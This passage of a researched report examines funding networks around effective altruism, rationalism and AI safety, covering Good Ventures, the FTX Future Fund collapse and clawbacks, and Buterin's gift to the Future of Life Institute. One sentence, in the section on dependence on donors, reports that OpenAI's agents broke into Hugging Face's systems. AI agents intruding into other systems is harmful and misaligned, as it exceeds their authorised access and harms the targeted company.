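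Moskovitz gave other reasons that had little to do with rationalists. Every cause he funded took energy, and those he lacked conviction about took more. After long thought, he was still not convinced that insect welfare deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to leave it to someone who felt strongly about it. He worried about retribution for the couple's work in national politics. He also believed the movement was becoming less attractive to other funders as it expanded into such areas.

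Reputation was part of the decision, but these comments suggest a broader motive. Moskovitz felt responsible for what recipients did with his money, no matter who had recommended the grant, and he no longer trusted others to choose for him. If he had cared only about appearances, he could have kept giving through an intermediary.

### Lightcone's response

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave the fullest account by a recipient in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone or almost any other organization involved in "rationality community building", even if that was a small part of the organization's work and there was a strong case for the rest.

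Lightcone's annual spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million. Good Ventures was only partly responsible, since Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants were worth $2.25 million a year and Lightcone had also lost FTX as a funder. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023 to help keep it going. SFF remained a funder, but Habryka estimated that about half of its assessors had to recuse themselves from considering Lightcone, often because they were friends with the staff.

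Habryka argued that Lightcone had lost its funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, and cited Open Philanthropy's own research. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people it thought were doing good work on its priorities and asked what had helped them. It weighted each answer by how much impact it expected the person to have, then compared the results with each organization's cost. In this comparison, a lower figure means more impact for the money.

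| Organization | Cost per point of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a summer programme run mostly by volunteers | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

By this measure LessWrong did nearly twice as well as 80,000 Hours. But the survey was only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered, and it was clearly biased. Its respondents were people Open Philanthropy already valued, so an organization that supplied recruits to that community would score well. The results would not show any harm the organization did elsewhere, which was the kind of harm Moskovitz complained about.

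Habryka went further in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that from about mid-2023 or early 2024, Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be obviously safe as well as good, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which the hosts read out.

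A listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this explanation as too simple, and quoted his remark that energy, attention, stress and political influence are "more finite than capital". Habryka has an interest in the dispute because he heads an organization that lost money. But he and the foundation agree on the central fact that Good Ventures was overruling its advisers about what to fund.

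Despite the break, Moskovitz gave Lightcone just over $3 million through SFF in 2026, using a process whose software Lightcone had helped build. He may have changed his mind about Lightcone, or he may have been willing to follow SFF's assessors where he would not follow his own. By the standard he set in 2024, he is as responsible for this money as for any grant from Good Ventures.

### Dependence on one donor

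A dominant donor can influence what people in a field say without giving instructions. Researchers who hope for a grant try to guess what the donor dislikes and avoid it. If the donor's limits are unclear, they will probably avoid more than they need to, and their colleagues may never hear the arguments they left out.

Something like this seems to have happened after the exits. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it and promised to try to reduce it. But he had also decided to explain less and be "less legible", because he thought people in effective altruism used each new detail as an opening for further attacks. This was an understandable reaction to a hostile discussion, but it made the limits harder to see and so probably made the chilling effect worse.

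The argument over conservative politics is an example of the confusion. Habryka said Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything that looked right-wing in American terms. One reader called this false, and others pointed to three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian origins, for work on immigration, and to a 2021 grant to a criminal justice group at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had not always had a general ban, but they are weak evidence about its funding of AI policy work after 2023. In October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, which implies that it had been more restrictive before.

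Moskovitz replied mainly that his power came from the absence of other donors, not from formal control. He wrote that he had never wanted to dominate the field and would gladly leave Open Philanthropy's board, where he did not have a controlling vote. If other people funded the causes he disliked, he said, his opinion of those causes would matter less. He also thought critics blamed him even for things he didn't fund.

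This reply is fair as far as his intentions go. No donor has a duty to pay for work he dislikes, and an organization that needed one couple's money to survive was fragile before they stopped giving. The exits were also small and partly temporary. In the same 2025 update, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to research on digital minds and to some work on the long-term future.

But the 5 percent is a share of the foundation's budget. A cut that is minor for Good Ventures can remove much of a recipient's income, with little time to replace it. Open Philanthropy had helped create this dependence. In 2017, for example, it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It was more careful with GiveWell, since Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving together pay no more than 20 percent of GiveWell's operating costs.

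More donors would reduce the danger, and Coefficient Giving is now looking for them, but most of the outside money it reported in 2025 went to global health, where recipients already had other funders. The most likely new source of money for AI safety is the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) reports Berger's forecast that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Stan worries that such independent scrutiny will come to depend on the market value of the companies being examined. AI safety groups would then have more donors, but many of those donors would lose money if the AI companies did badly.

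## The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which Bankman-Fried financed mainly with his fortune from FTX. Three colleagues also made large contributions: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda Research, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, two of FTX's senior engineers. Everyone who depended on the fund lost its support in a single week of November 2022, less than nine months after it opened, whereas most of Good Ventures' recipients kept their funding when it withdrew from some of its causes in 2024.

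### A fund for the long-term future

According to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), Bankman-Fried set out at 20 to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible to donate it. William MacAskill had suggested the idea to him when Bankman-Fried was a student. MacAskill joined the fund's team, along with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The chief executive was Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

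The team's stated purpose was "to improve humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could give $1 billion, nearly twice what Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023. Its interests included AI, pandemics, economic growth, relations between the great powers and effective altruism.

Beckstead told readers that the fund would pay for animal welfare work only where that was one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. The team thought animals mattered morally, but expected their fate to depend on humanity's course. One reader was surprised to see economic growth on the fund's list, since longtermists usually prefer to work on preventing particular catastrophes. Beckstead replied that growth was also good from a longtermist point of view, though the team was more interested in AI and biological risks.

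The fund also published a list of projects it wanted somebody to start, preferably ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It offered $5,000 for each new idea it added to the list, as Beckstead (2022) announced in *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*.

### Regranting and the open call

The fund's favourite method was regranting. It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to distribute, and invited at least 50 others, who had no budgets, to recommend grants. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved it within 72 hours. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes a law student who was about to accept a job at a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and the student went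 into biosecurity policy instead.

The fund's staff hoped that regrantors would find people the staff would have missed. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* promised that the regrantors would not just be a "who's who" of effective altruism. They still came from a fairly narrow group, because the fund wanted people "who share our values". The fund kept their names private. Some readers defended this, arguing that applicants would otherwise flatter the regrantors or design projects to suit them. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether a regrantor was a friend of the person who got the money.

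The fund hoped its open call would attract technology founders from outside its own circles. It took applications for three weeks from February 28, received more than 1,700 and funded 69. Most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working in its fields. A reader pointed out that three weeks is not long for someone outside those circles with a full-time job to plan a new organization.

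By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |

Regrantors made most of the grants, but the staff decided where more than half of the money went. The staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, themselves. So although more than 100 people had a say in the fund's giving, they didn't change its direction very much.

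### The grants by movement

Beckstead and colleagues sorted the 262 grants into eleven areas. The table combines the four smallest areas and adds the most closely related movement and a likely example for each.

| Area | Grants | Amount | Nearest movement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | Effective altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism, about $14 million |
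| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | Longtermism | HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine, $10 million investment |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | AI safety | Ought, which built an AI research assistant, $5 million |
| Other | 17 | $16 million | Mostly longtermism | Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, $15 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million | Effective altruism | Atlas Fellowship, for talented high school students, $5 million |
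| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million | Rationalist community, loosely | Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, $1 million investment |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million | None | None given |
| Values, great powers, research, space | 30 | About $6 million | Mostly longtermism | None given |

This list has no separate area for the rationalist community. The clearest rationalist grant is $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure for LessWrong, events and an office that Lightcone ran for effective altruist organizations. Some of the money for "epistemic institutions" also counts as rationalist funding, because many rationalists are enthusiastic about forecasting, but other people who care about forecasting would object to being called rationalists.

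The fund seems to have given little or nothing to transhumanism. None of its eleven areas covers life extension, brain research or human enhancement, and none of the grants described in the update was for these purposes. The fund did support HelixNano, a biotechnology company, but for vaccine trials. The update describes only some of the 262 grants, so the others could include a small transhumanist one.

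In a 2023 lawsuit, lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate quoted a memo by Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation. The two had considered buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru, where effective altruists could shelter from a catastrophe and scientists could work on human genetic enhancement. They never bought it. The memo suggests that at least two people around the foundation found transhumanist ideas attractive, though the Future Fund's money went elsewhere.

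The records are less certain than they look in the tables. EA Forum's *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the fund's total grants at around $100 million. Longterm Wiki's entry on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) gives commitments of about $160 million. The higher figure is close to June's $132 million plus the $25 million that the fund then expected to approve soon. The difference between the totals may come from promises that FTX never paid. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, had disappeared from the fund's website after August, and asked why. Another reader, from the University of California, Irvine, could not confirm that the FTX Foundation was a registered American charity.

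### The collapse and the clawbacks

FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda. When doubts about Alameda's finances spread in early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their open letter, the team wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

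People who had already received their money risked a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate demands the return of money that the failed company paid out before it collapsed. A gift from an insolvent company leaves its creditors with less money and nothing in return, so the law often lets the estate recover it, even from an honest recipient. Charities had faced the same demands after Bernard Madoff's fraud, and many had already spent the money.

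Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, made the largest known repayment to the FTX estate. In December 2023, its *EV updates* announced that its two charities, one in the United States and one in Britain, had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A discussion in *Habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread started by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, gives the American charity's share as about $22.5 million. Most of that had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to win.

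Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the American payment. Effective Ventures did not name a donor, but said it had used any non-FTX money with the original donor's knowledge and support. BERI, the Berkeley charity that had helped to start SFF, also returned all its FTX money. Individuals with small regrants fared better, because the estate told the court that suing many of them would cost more than it was worth.

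### The Berkeley hotel

The best-known clawback case concerned Lightcone. In 2022 it was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million to turn into a conference venue, now called Lighthaven. In 2024 the estate sought about $5 million in a suit against Lightcone, its legal sponsor (the Center for Applied Rationality), and the company that held the hotel.

Most of the $5 million was for projects other than the venue that drew the publicity. By Habryka's account, about $4 million was grants for LessWrong, a related AI forum and Lightcone's shared offices, and nearly all of it had been spent or committed by the time FTX failed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for the hotel purchase. The sale closed on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy, so the deposit was due back to FTX just as Lightcone's contacts there were disappearing. Habryka said the title company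 handling the sale still held the money and had not managed to return it.

Habryka recalled that FTX staff had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and he thought nobody would have taken the risk of funding the venue without FTX in the background. Tallinn provided the mortgage.

Some effective altruists asked why Lightcone had not returned the money and why it had ignored the estate's messages in 2023. Habryka answered that there was nothing left to return and that every lawyer he consulted had advised him to wait. He later thought the advice was a mistake. He offered a settlement worth several hundred thousand dollars, which the estate rejected. One reader pointed out that the donations had at least paid for some good work by the charity, while FTX's customers got nothing.

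Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. Tallinn and SFF's parent organization supplied the money, partly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn would withhold half of what SFF's assessors recommended for Lightcone until the withheld amount reached $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. Lightcone also spent about 15 percent of what FTX had given it on legal fees.

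### Who survived, and who helped

No complete list of the projects that closed seems to exist. The fund's programmes ended at once, including a prize of up to $1.5 million, announced in September, for arguments that would change its views on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Lightcone closed its shared offices that March, though its leaders cited doubts about the community as well as money. Many larger recipients survived. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the organization directed more than $50 million in 2025, over three times its grant from FTX.

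Other organizations quickly offered help. EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists an emergency fund from Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organization, on November 13, and Open Philanthropy's call for applications on November 16. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had never received their FTX money and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It considered only applicants in its longtermist areas: AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist part of effective altruism.

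Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy invited other donors who could give at least $100,000 to contribute to its effort or to request particular kinds of applications, which it would forward if the applicants agreed. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change career plans, and made separate grants to organizations.

These arrangements are evidence of a network. The remaining donors knew who had lost funding, already had a place to contact them and shared applications within days. A scientist who loses a grant from an unrelated foundation would rarely get a response like this. Beckstead's move from Open Philanthropy to FTX probably helped too, since the two funders already judged projects in similar ways.

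But the other donors did not replace most of what FTX had promised. We would expect them to have done so if they had been carrying out one programme. Open Philanthropy became more cautious. According to Longterm Wiki, it paused new longtermist funding in November 2022 because of FTX's collapse and a fall in Meta's share price, and then set a new standard for grants. More projects were competing for less money, so some that FTX would have supported no longer qualified. Open Philanthropy also refused Habryka's request for money to settle with the estate, while Tallinn later helped to pay. Buterin and McCaleb supported Lightcone separately.

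The comparison is confounded because the fall in Meta's shares and in cryptocurrency prices made the other donors poorer at the same time. They may have wanted to give more than they could afford. But they chose whom to rescue according to their own priorities, and they made different choices about Lightcone. This looks like emergency fundraising in a close community, with more coordination than usual but no common budget.

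### The argument over the fraud

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. By then, critics and effective altruists had argued for more than a year about whether his beliefs had led him to commit fraud. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, Kahn (2022) reported "rage" and "self-hatred" in the days after FTX collapsed.

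Critics point first to Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round increases the world's value by 2 percent on average (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). After ten rounds the average gain is 22 percent, but the chance that the world still exists is about 1 in 840.

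Donors who think each extra dollar does as much good as the last lack one reason other gamblers have to stop, which is that a second fortune would add much less to their own comfort than the first. Using customers' deposits to cover Alameda's bets looks like the same reasoning applied to other people's money. Torres argued soon after FTX's collapse that longtermism makes this worse, because a vast future can seem to outweigh almost any harm done today.

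The critics' strongest evidence came from Ellison, who testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total good they produce) and did not think rules against lying and stealing fit that view. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account agrees with what he had said publicly about risk.

MacAskill replied within days of the collapse that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. MacAskill pointed to passages in his own books and in other effective altruists' writing that reject doing serious harm for a greater good. Others argued that the fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards, given the harm to customers and the damage to every cause Bankman-Fried had supported. The assumption about money was also doubtful, because a donor's tenth billion would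 do much less good than the first.

These replies show that effective altruism as its leaders describe it does not permit fraud. Its ideas may still have influenced Bankman-Fried, who might have accepted the arithmetic and ignored the rules. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that November, however, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. If that was true, ideology explains the fraud less well, but it is also harder to explain why he set up the fund.

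Some effective altruists also blamed their own leaders. *TIME* reported in March 2023 that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned several leaders about his conduct from 2018, years before the Future Fund opened. The warnings concerned dishonesty and poor management, not the later theft of deposits. Trust within the network seems to have outweighed the evidence, much as it had in Open Philanthropy's early grants to MIRI, but with far worse results. Prosecutors charged none of the Future Fund's staff.

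## Vitalik Buterin, Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute

FTX left many groups without cryptocurrency money it had promised them, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more than its donor expected. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI tokens that he thought it could sell for $10 million to $25 million, and by his account it raised roughly $500 million. His gift is usually valued at about $665 million, more than 60 times the $10 million that Elon Musk pledged in 2015 for FLI's first large programme.

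### Musk's pledge and the 2015 grants

In January 2015, 79 people attended an FLI conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, which Tallinn paid for. FLI also published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and its signatories included heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk gave their concern as his reason for donating. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, welcomed the donation and noted that Musk was already one of its advisers (CSER, 2015).

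FLI then ran a grant competition for researchers at universities and other nonprofits. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 teams requested a total of about $100 million, and that FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. A panel met in late June to choose among the full proposals, and FLI announced 37 winners on July 1.

Musk allowed FLI to spend up to $6 million of his money on this round, at $2 million a year for three years. If many of the best projects lasted only one or two years, the first year's $2 million would run out, while some of the third year's money would go unused. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which let the panel fund shorter projects and some good proposals it would otherwise have turned down. Open Philanthropy explained this reasoning in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

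The Future of Life Institute has published several totals for the round, from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The individual awards in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million.

| Recipient | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom's new AI research centre at Oxford | 1 | $1,500,000 |
| MIRI, including its AI Impacts project | 2 | $299,310 |
| Center for Applied Rationality and the SPARC summer programme | 2 | $199,807 |
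| Centre for Effective Altruism | 1 | $119,670 |
| Other researchers, mostly at universities | 31 | $4,586,043 |

A little under a third of the money therefore went to longtermist, rationalist and effective altruist projects. Bostrom's grant was more than four times as large as the next largest, which went to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Most of the other winners were academics with no obvious tie to the movements. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Heather Roff of the University of Denver studied how people could keep control of autonomous weapons.

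In 2015, the people choosing and funding the projects often knew the applicants. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. His friend Nick Beckstead took part in Open Philanthropy's decision and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the applicants. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed these ties, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety groups. But the same few people would influence several donors over the next seven years, as the single-project view leads us to expect. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy, where he reviewed MIRI's research, and Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund.

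FLI's panel chose these recipients, and Musk's money reached the rationalists and effective altruists only because the panel selected them. Judged by his direct gifts to the movements, excluding OpenAI, he barely qualifies as a shared funder.

### Musk since 2015

In August 2022 Musk recommended William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, and called it "a close match for my philosophy". His philanthropy shows little sign of longtermism, though critics often quote the remark as evidence that it guides him. FLI, the one organization in these movements that he was known to have supported generously, received only $21,898 from all donors in 2022, according to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. Musk could have given elsewhere anonymously, but no large gift from him to a longtermist group has become public since.

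*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that Musk's own foundation held more than $9 billion and had given away $237 million in 2023. More than half of that went to a nonprofit run by his associates that was starting a school in Texas, which a longtermist might support but probably wouldn't make a top priority.

Musk signed FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Reuters reported at the time that FLI was funded mainly by the Musk Foundation, citing the European Union's register of lobbyists. This was badly wrong over FLI's whole history, because Buterin had by then given it many times more. The report helped establish the idea that FLI was Musk's institute.

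By July 2023 Musk had announced his own AI company. FLI now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, and its *Finances* page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. The rule covers companies, so it doesn't clearly exclude Musk as a private donor. Unlike Buterin, Musk does not seem to have publicly attacked FLI's later campaigns.

### What Buterin's tokens were worth

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed, sent Buterin about half of all its coins without being asked, so they could advertise that the founder of Ethereum owned half the supply. The creators of other joke currencies did the same. One forum history, *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, puts the peak value of his holdings at about $13 billion and credits effective altruists with encouraging him to sell or donate them.

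Nobody could have sold the coins for $13 billion. The paper value of a holding is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but the latest price may come from a tiny trade. Suppose you own 1,000 coins that last sold for $1 each, and that these are the only people willing to buy:

| Coins wanted | Price offered | You would receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.00 | $100 |
| 200 | $0.60 | $120 |
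| 300 | $0.30 | $90 |
| 400 | $0.10 | $40 |

Your coins are worth $1,000 on paper, but selling them all today would bring in $350. Selling slowly might bring in more if new buyers arrived, or less if the coins went out of fashion. News that a large owner was selling could also scare buyers away.

Buterin expected the fashion to pass and hurried to sell. *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a CoinDesk article reposted by MEXC, summarizes his account of the sale, which he posted on X in March 2026. The key to his coins was split between two 78-digit numbers. One was on paper in his backpack and the other was in a closet in Canada, so he had to phone his stepmother to have her read it out. He sold what he could and divided the remaining Shiba Inu coins equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid-19 emergency.

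McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that the coins for India, with some other joke tokens, were worth an estimated $1.2 billion on the day of the gift. That was more than foreign governments had given India. FLI's half was worth a little over half as much on paper, probably because the price had fallen by the time FLI recorded it.

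FLI's accounts show where the money went from there. A charity records donated property at its value on the day it arrives and reports a loss if the property sells for less.

| FLI's accounts | Amount |
|---|---|
| All contributions in 2021, nearly all from Buterin | $670.5 million |
| Loss on assets sold in 2021 | −$123.6 million |
| Loss on investments in 2022 | −$150.8 million |
| Left before interest and spending | $396.1 million |

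After the first loss, FLI had about $547 million, close to Buterin's figure of roughly $500 million. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* records the 2022 loss, which came in a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrency. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the original tokens. By the end of 2022, FLI held only $28,400 in digital assets.

The gift was worth $665 million, about $500 million or about $400 million, depending on when it is valued. Buterin thought he was giving $10 million to $25 million, so none of these figures is a good guide to how strongly he believed in FLI.

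### Where the money went

| Year | Contributions to FLI | FLI's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million |

Most of FLI's 2022 spending went to other charities, including new ones it had set up. It granted $372.7 million that year, of which about $162.6 million established the Lightcone Foundation, which is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a page for grant-seekers, dates this transfer to 2025, but the foundation's 2022 return, as reproduced by Siviq, shows income of $163.3 million. Another related charity, the Future of Life Foundation, took in $25.0 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ. Together, the two foundations account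 for about half of the total FLI granted.

The money now comes back to FLI in instalments. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, or 99 percent of its income, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. Adding FLI's grants for 2022 and 2025 therefore counts some of Buterin's money twice. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on the Lightcone Foundation's board.

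Of the $46.2 million FLI spent in 2025, $26.7 million went to grants to other charities, $5.8 million to marketing and communications, and $5.0 million to staff. FLI has also named a fellowship programme for young researchers in "AI existential safety" after Buterin. The EA Forum's *Vitalik Buterin* page lists the programme among its posts about him.

FLI has other shared funders. According to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy has given it a total of $1.9 million and SFF at least $500,000, both small amounts compared with Buterin's gift. Tallinn has donated in the past and still sits on FLI's five-member board.

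### From Thiel Fellow to donor

Buterin received a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship in 2014, when he was 20. He had already left university and published his plan for Ethereum. Ethereum made him rich, and he later gave to three organizations Thiel had supported: MIRI, the Methuselah Foundation and the SENS Research Foundation.

| Recipient | Date | Gift | Nearest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2017 and 2021 | $5.4 million credited in total | AI safety, rationalist community |
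| SENS Research Foundation | 2018 | About $2.4 million in ether | Transhumanism |
| Methuselah Foundation | 2021 | 1,000 ether and a block of joke tokens called Dogelon Mars | Transhumanism |
| GiveWell | 2021 | $50 million to $54 million in ether | Effective altruism |
| CryptoRelief | 2021 | Tokens worth $1.2 billion on paper | None |
| FLI | 2021 | Tokens worth about $665 million on paper | AI safety, longtermism |
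| Ukrainian relief | 2022 | 1,500 ether, about $5 million | None |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2023 | $1 million | Rationalist community |

Critics can point to a real connection between Thiel and Buterin, who funded the same anti-ageing and AI groups. Thiel's foundation awarded a fellowship to Buterin, then a young man with unusual ideas, and seven years later Buterin was funding several of the causes Thiel had promoted at the Palace of Fine Arts. But the fellowship did not require anyone to support those causes, and Thiel had all but stopped giving to MIRI by the time Buterin made his first large gift to it in 2017. Buterin also reads and argues with rationalist writers such as Scott Alexander, and could easily have found MIRI without Thiel's help.

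Buterin's giving covers at least as many of the movements as Tallinn's does, and life extension has a larger place in it. His gifts unrelated to the movements are also among his largest. By Buterin's account, CryptoRelief sold its tokens about as successfully as FLI did. It used part of the money for medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, Buterin's own fund for pandemic research. The war is enough to explain his gift to Ukraine, which he split equally between a government appeal and the Unchain Fund, a humanitarian charity. Locke (2022), in *Russian-born Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin quietly donates $5 million to Ukraine relief*, described his support as quiet.

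### Defensive technology

Buterin set out the view behind much of this in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and be more careful with the rest. He called this "d/acc", a play on "e/acc", the movement for faster technological progress of every kind. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential.

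Biology offers the simplest example. A better method of making viruses could help a doctor or a murderer, but clean indoor air protects people from both natural and artificial diseases and can't be used to start a pandemic. Secure software similarly protects people against hackers. Buterin prefers defences that ordinary people can own, because a defence that depends on a powerful government or company also gives it a new weapon.

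Buterin was generally optimistic about technology but made an exception for AI. He thought superintelligent machines might displace humanity, and put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent. In a sequel published in January 2025, he discussed temporarily cutting the computing power available for AI worldwide by 90 percent or more, as a last resort if milder measures failed.

This view explains the gifts to Balvi, MIRI and FLI fairly well, but it fits the anti-ageing gifts less well because they don't defend people against an attacker. Buterin has long regarded ageing as a disaster that medicine should try to end, and in the 2023 essay he hoped that people might keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. Of all the main donors, he comes closest to the person Gebru and Torres describe, who wants radical life extension and human enhancement and fears extinction by AI.

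But Buterin suggested that effective altruists, libertarians, public health advocates and others could each support d/acc for their own reasons. His essay may also make his largest gifts look more planned than they were. He made them two years before he wrote it, and much of the money came from coins that strangers had sent him and that he wanted to get rid of.

### Buterin against FLI's campaigns

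In the post of March 13, 2026, Buterin distanced himself from FLI. When he made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan covering all the major risks to humanity, as well as work for peace and better public reasoning. It had since moved towards cultural and political campaigning. Buterin wrote that FLI explained the change by saying AGI was approaching quickly and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies.

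Buterin objected first to FLI's approach to biological weapons, which was to build restrictions into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they would refuse dangerous requests. He called such restrictions "very fragile", since users can trick a model into ignoring them or retrain it. Campaigners who rely on them will then want to ban open AI models, which anyone can modify, and he feared they would next help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world. He added that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, though those agencies can be a source of the danger. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* has the word "authoritarian" in its headline.

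A reasonable answer to the biological point is that even a fragile barrier stops careless or unskilled people, and FLI could also support clean air and vaccines. His worry about power is harder to dismiss, though he was "heartened" by FLI's research on avoiding concentrated power and by its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he praised for uniting conservatives, progressives and libertarians.

BitcoinEthereumNews.com reposted the CoinDesk article under a headline that went further than Buterin's post, with the phrases "Vitalik regrets it" and "$1 billion AI war chest". CoinDesk's own headline also included the $1 billion war chest, but not the regret. Half of the billion went to CryptoRelief. FLI spent about $80 million from 2023 to 2025, much of it on grants, though its related charities may have spent more.

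Buterin had raised his concerns privately with FLI several times before he went public. He had no further payments to withhold, unlike Moskovitz, who could stop funding groups he disapproved of. FLI describes Buterin as its "largest donor by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. His gift was unconditional, and FLI treats part of it as an endowment. This protects FLI from the dependence that worried Good Ventures' recipients, but it also means a donor's name and money can support a campaign he thinks is mistaken.

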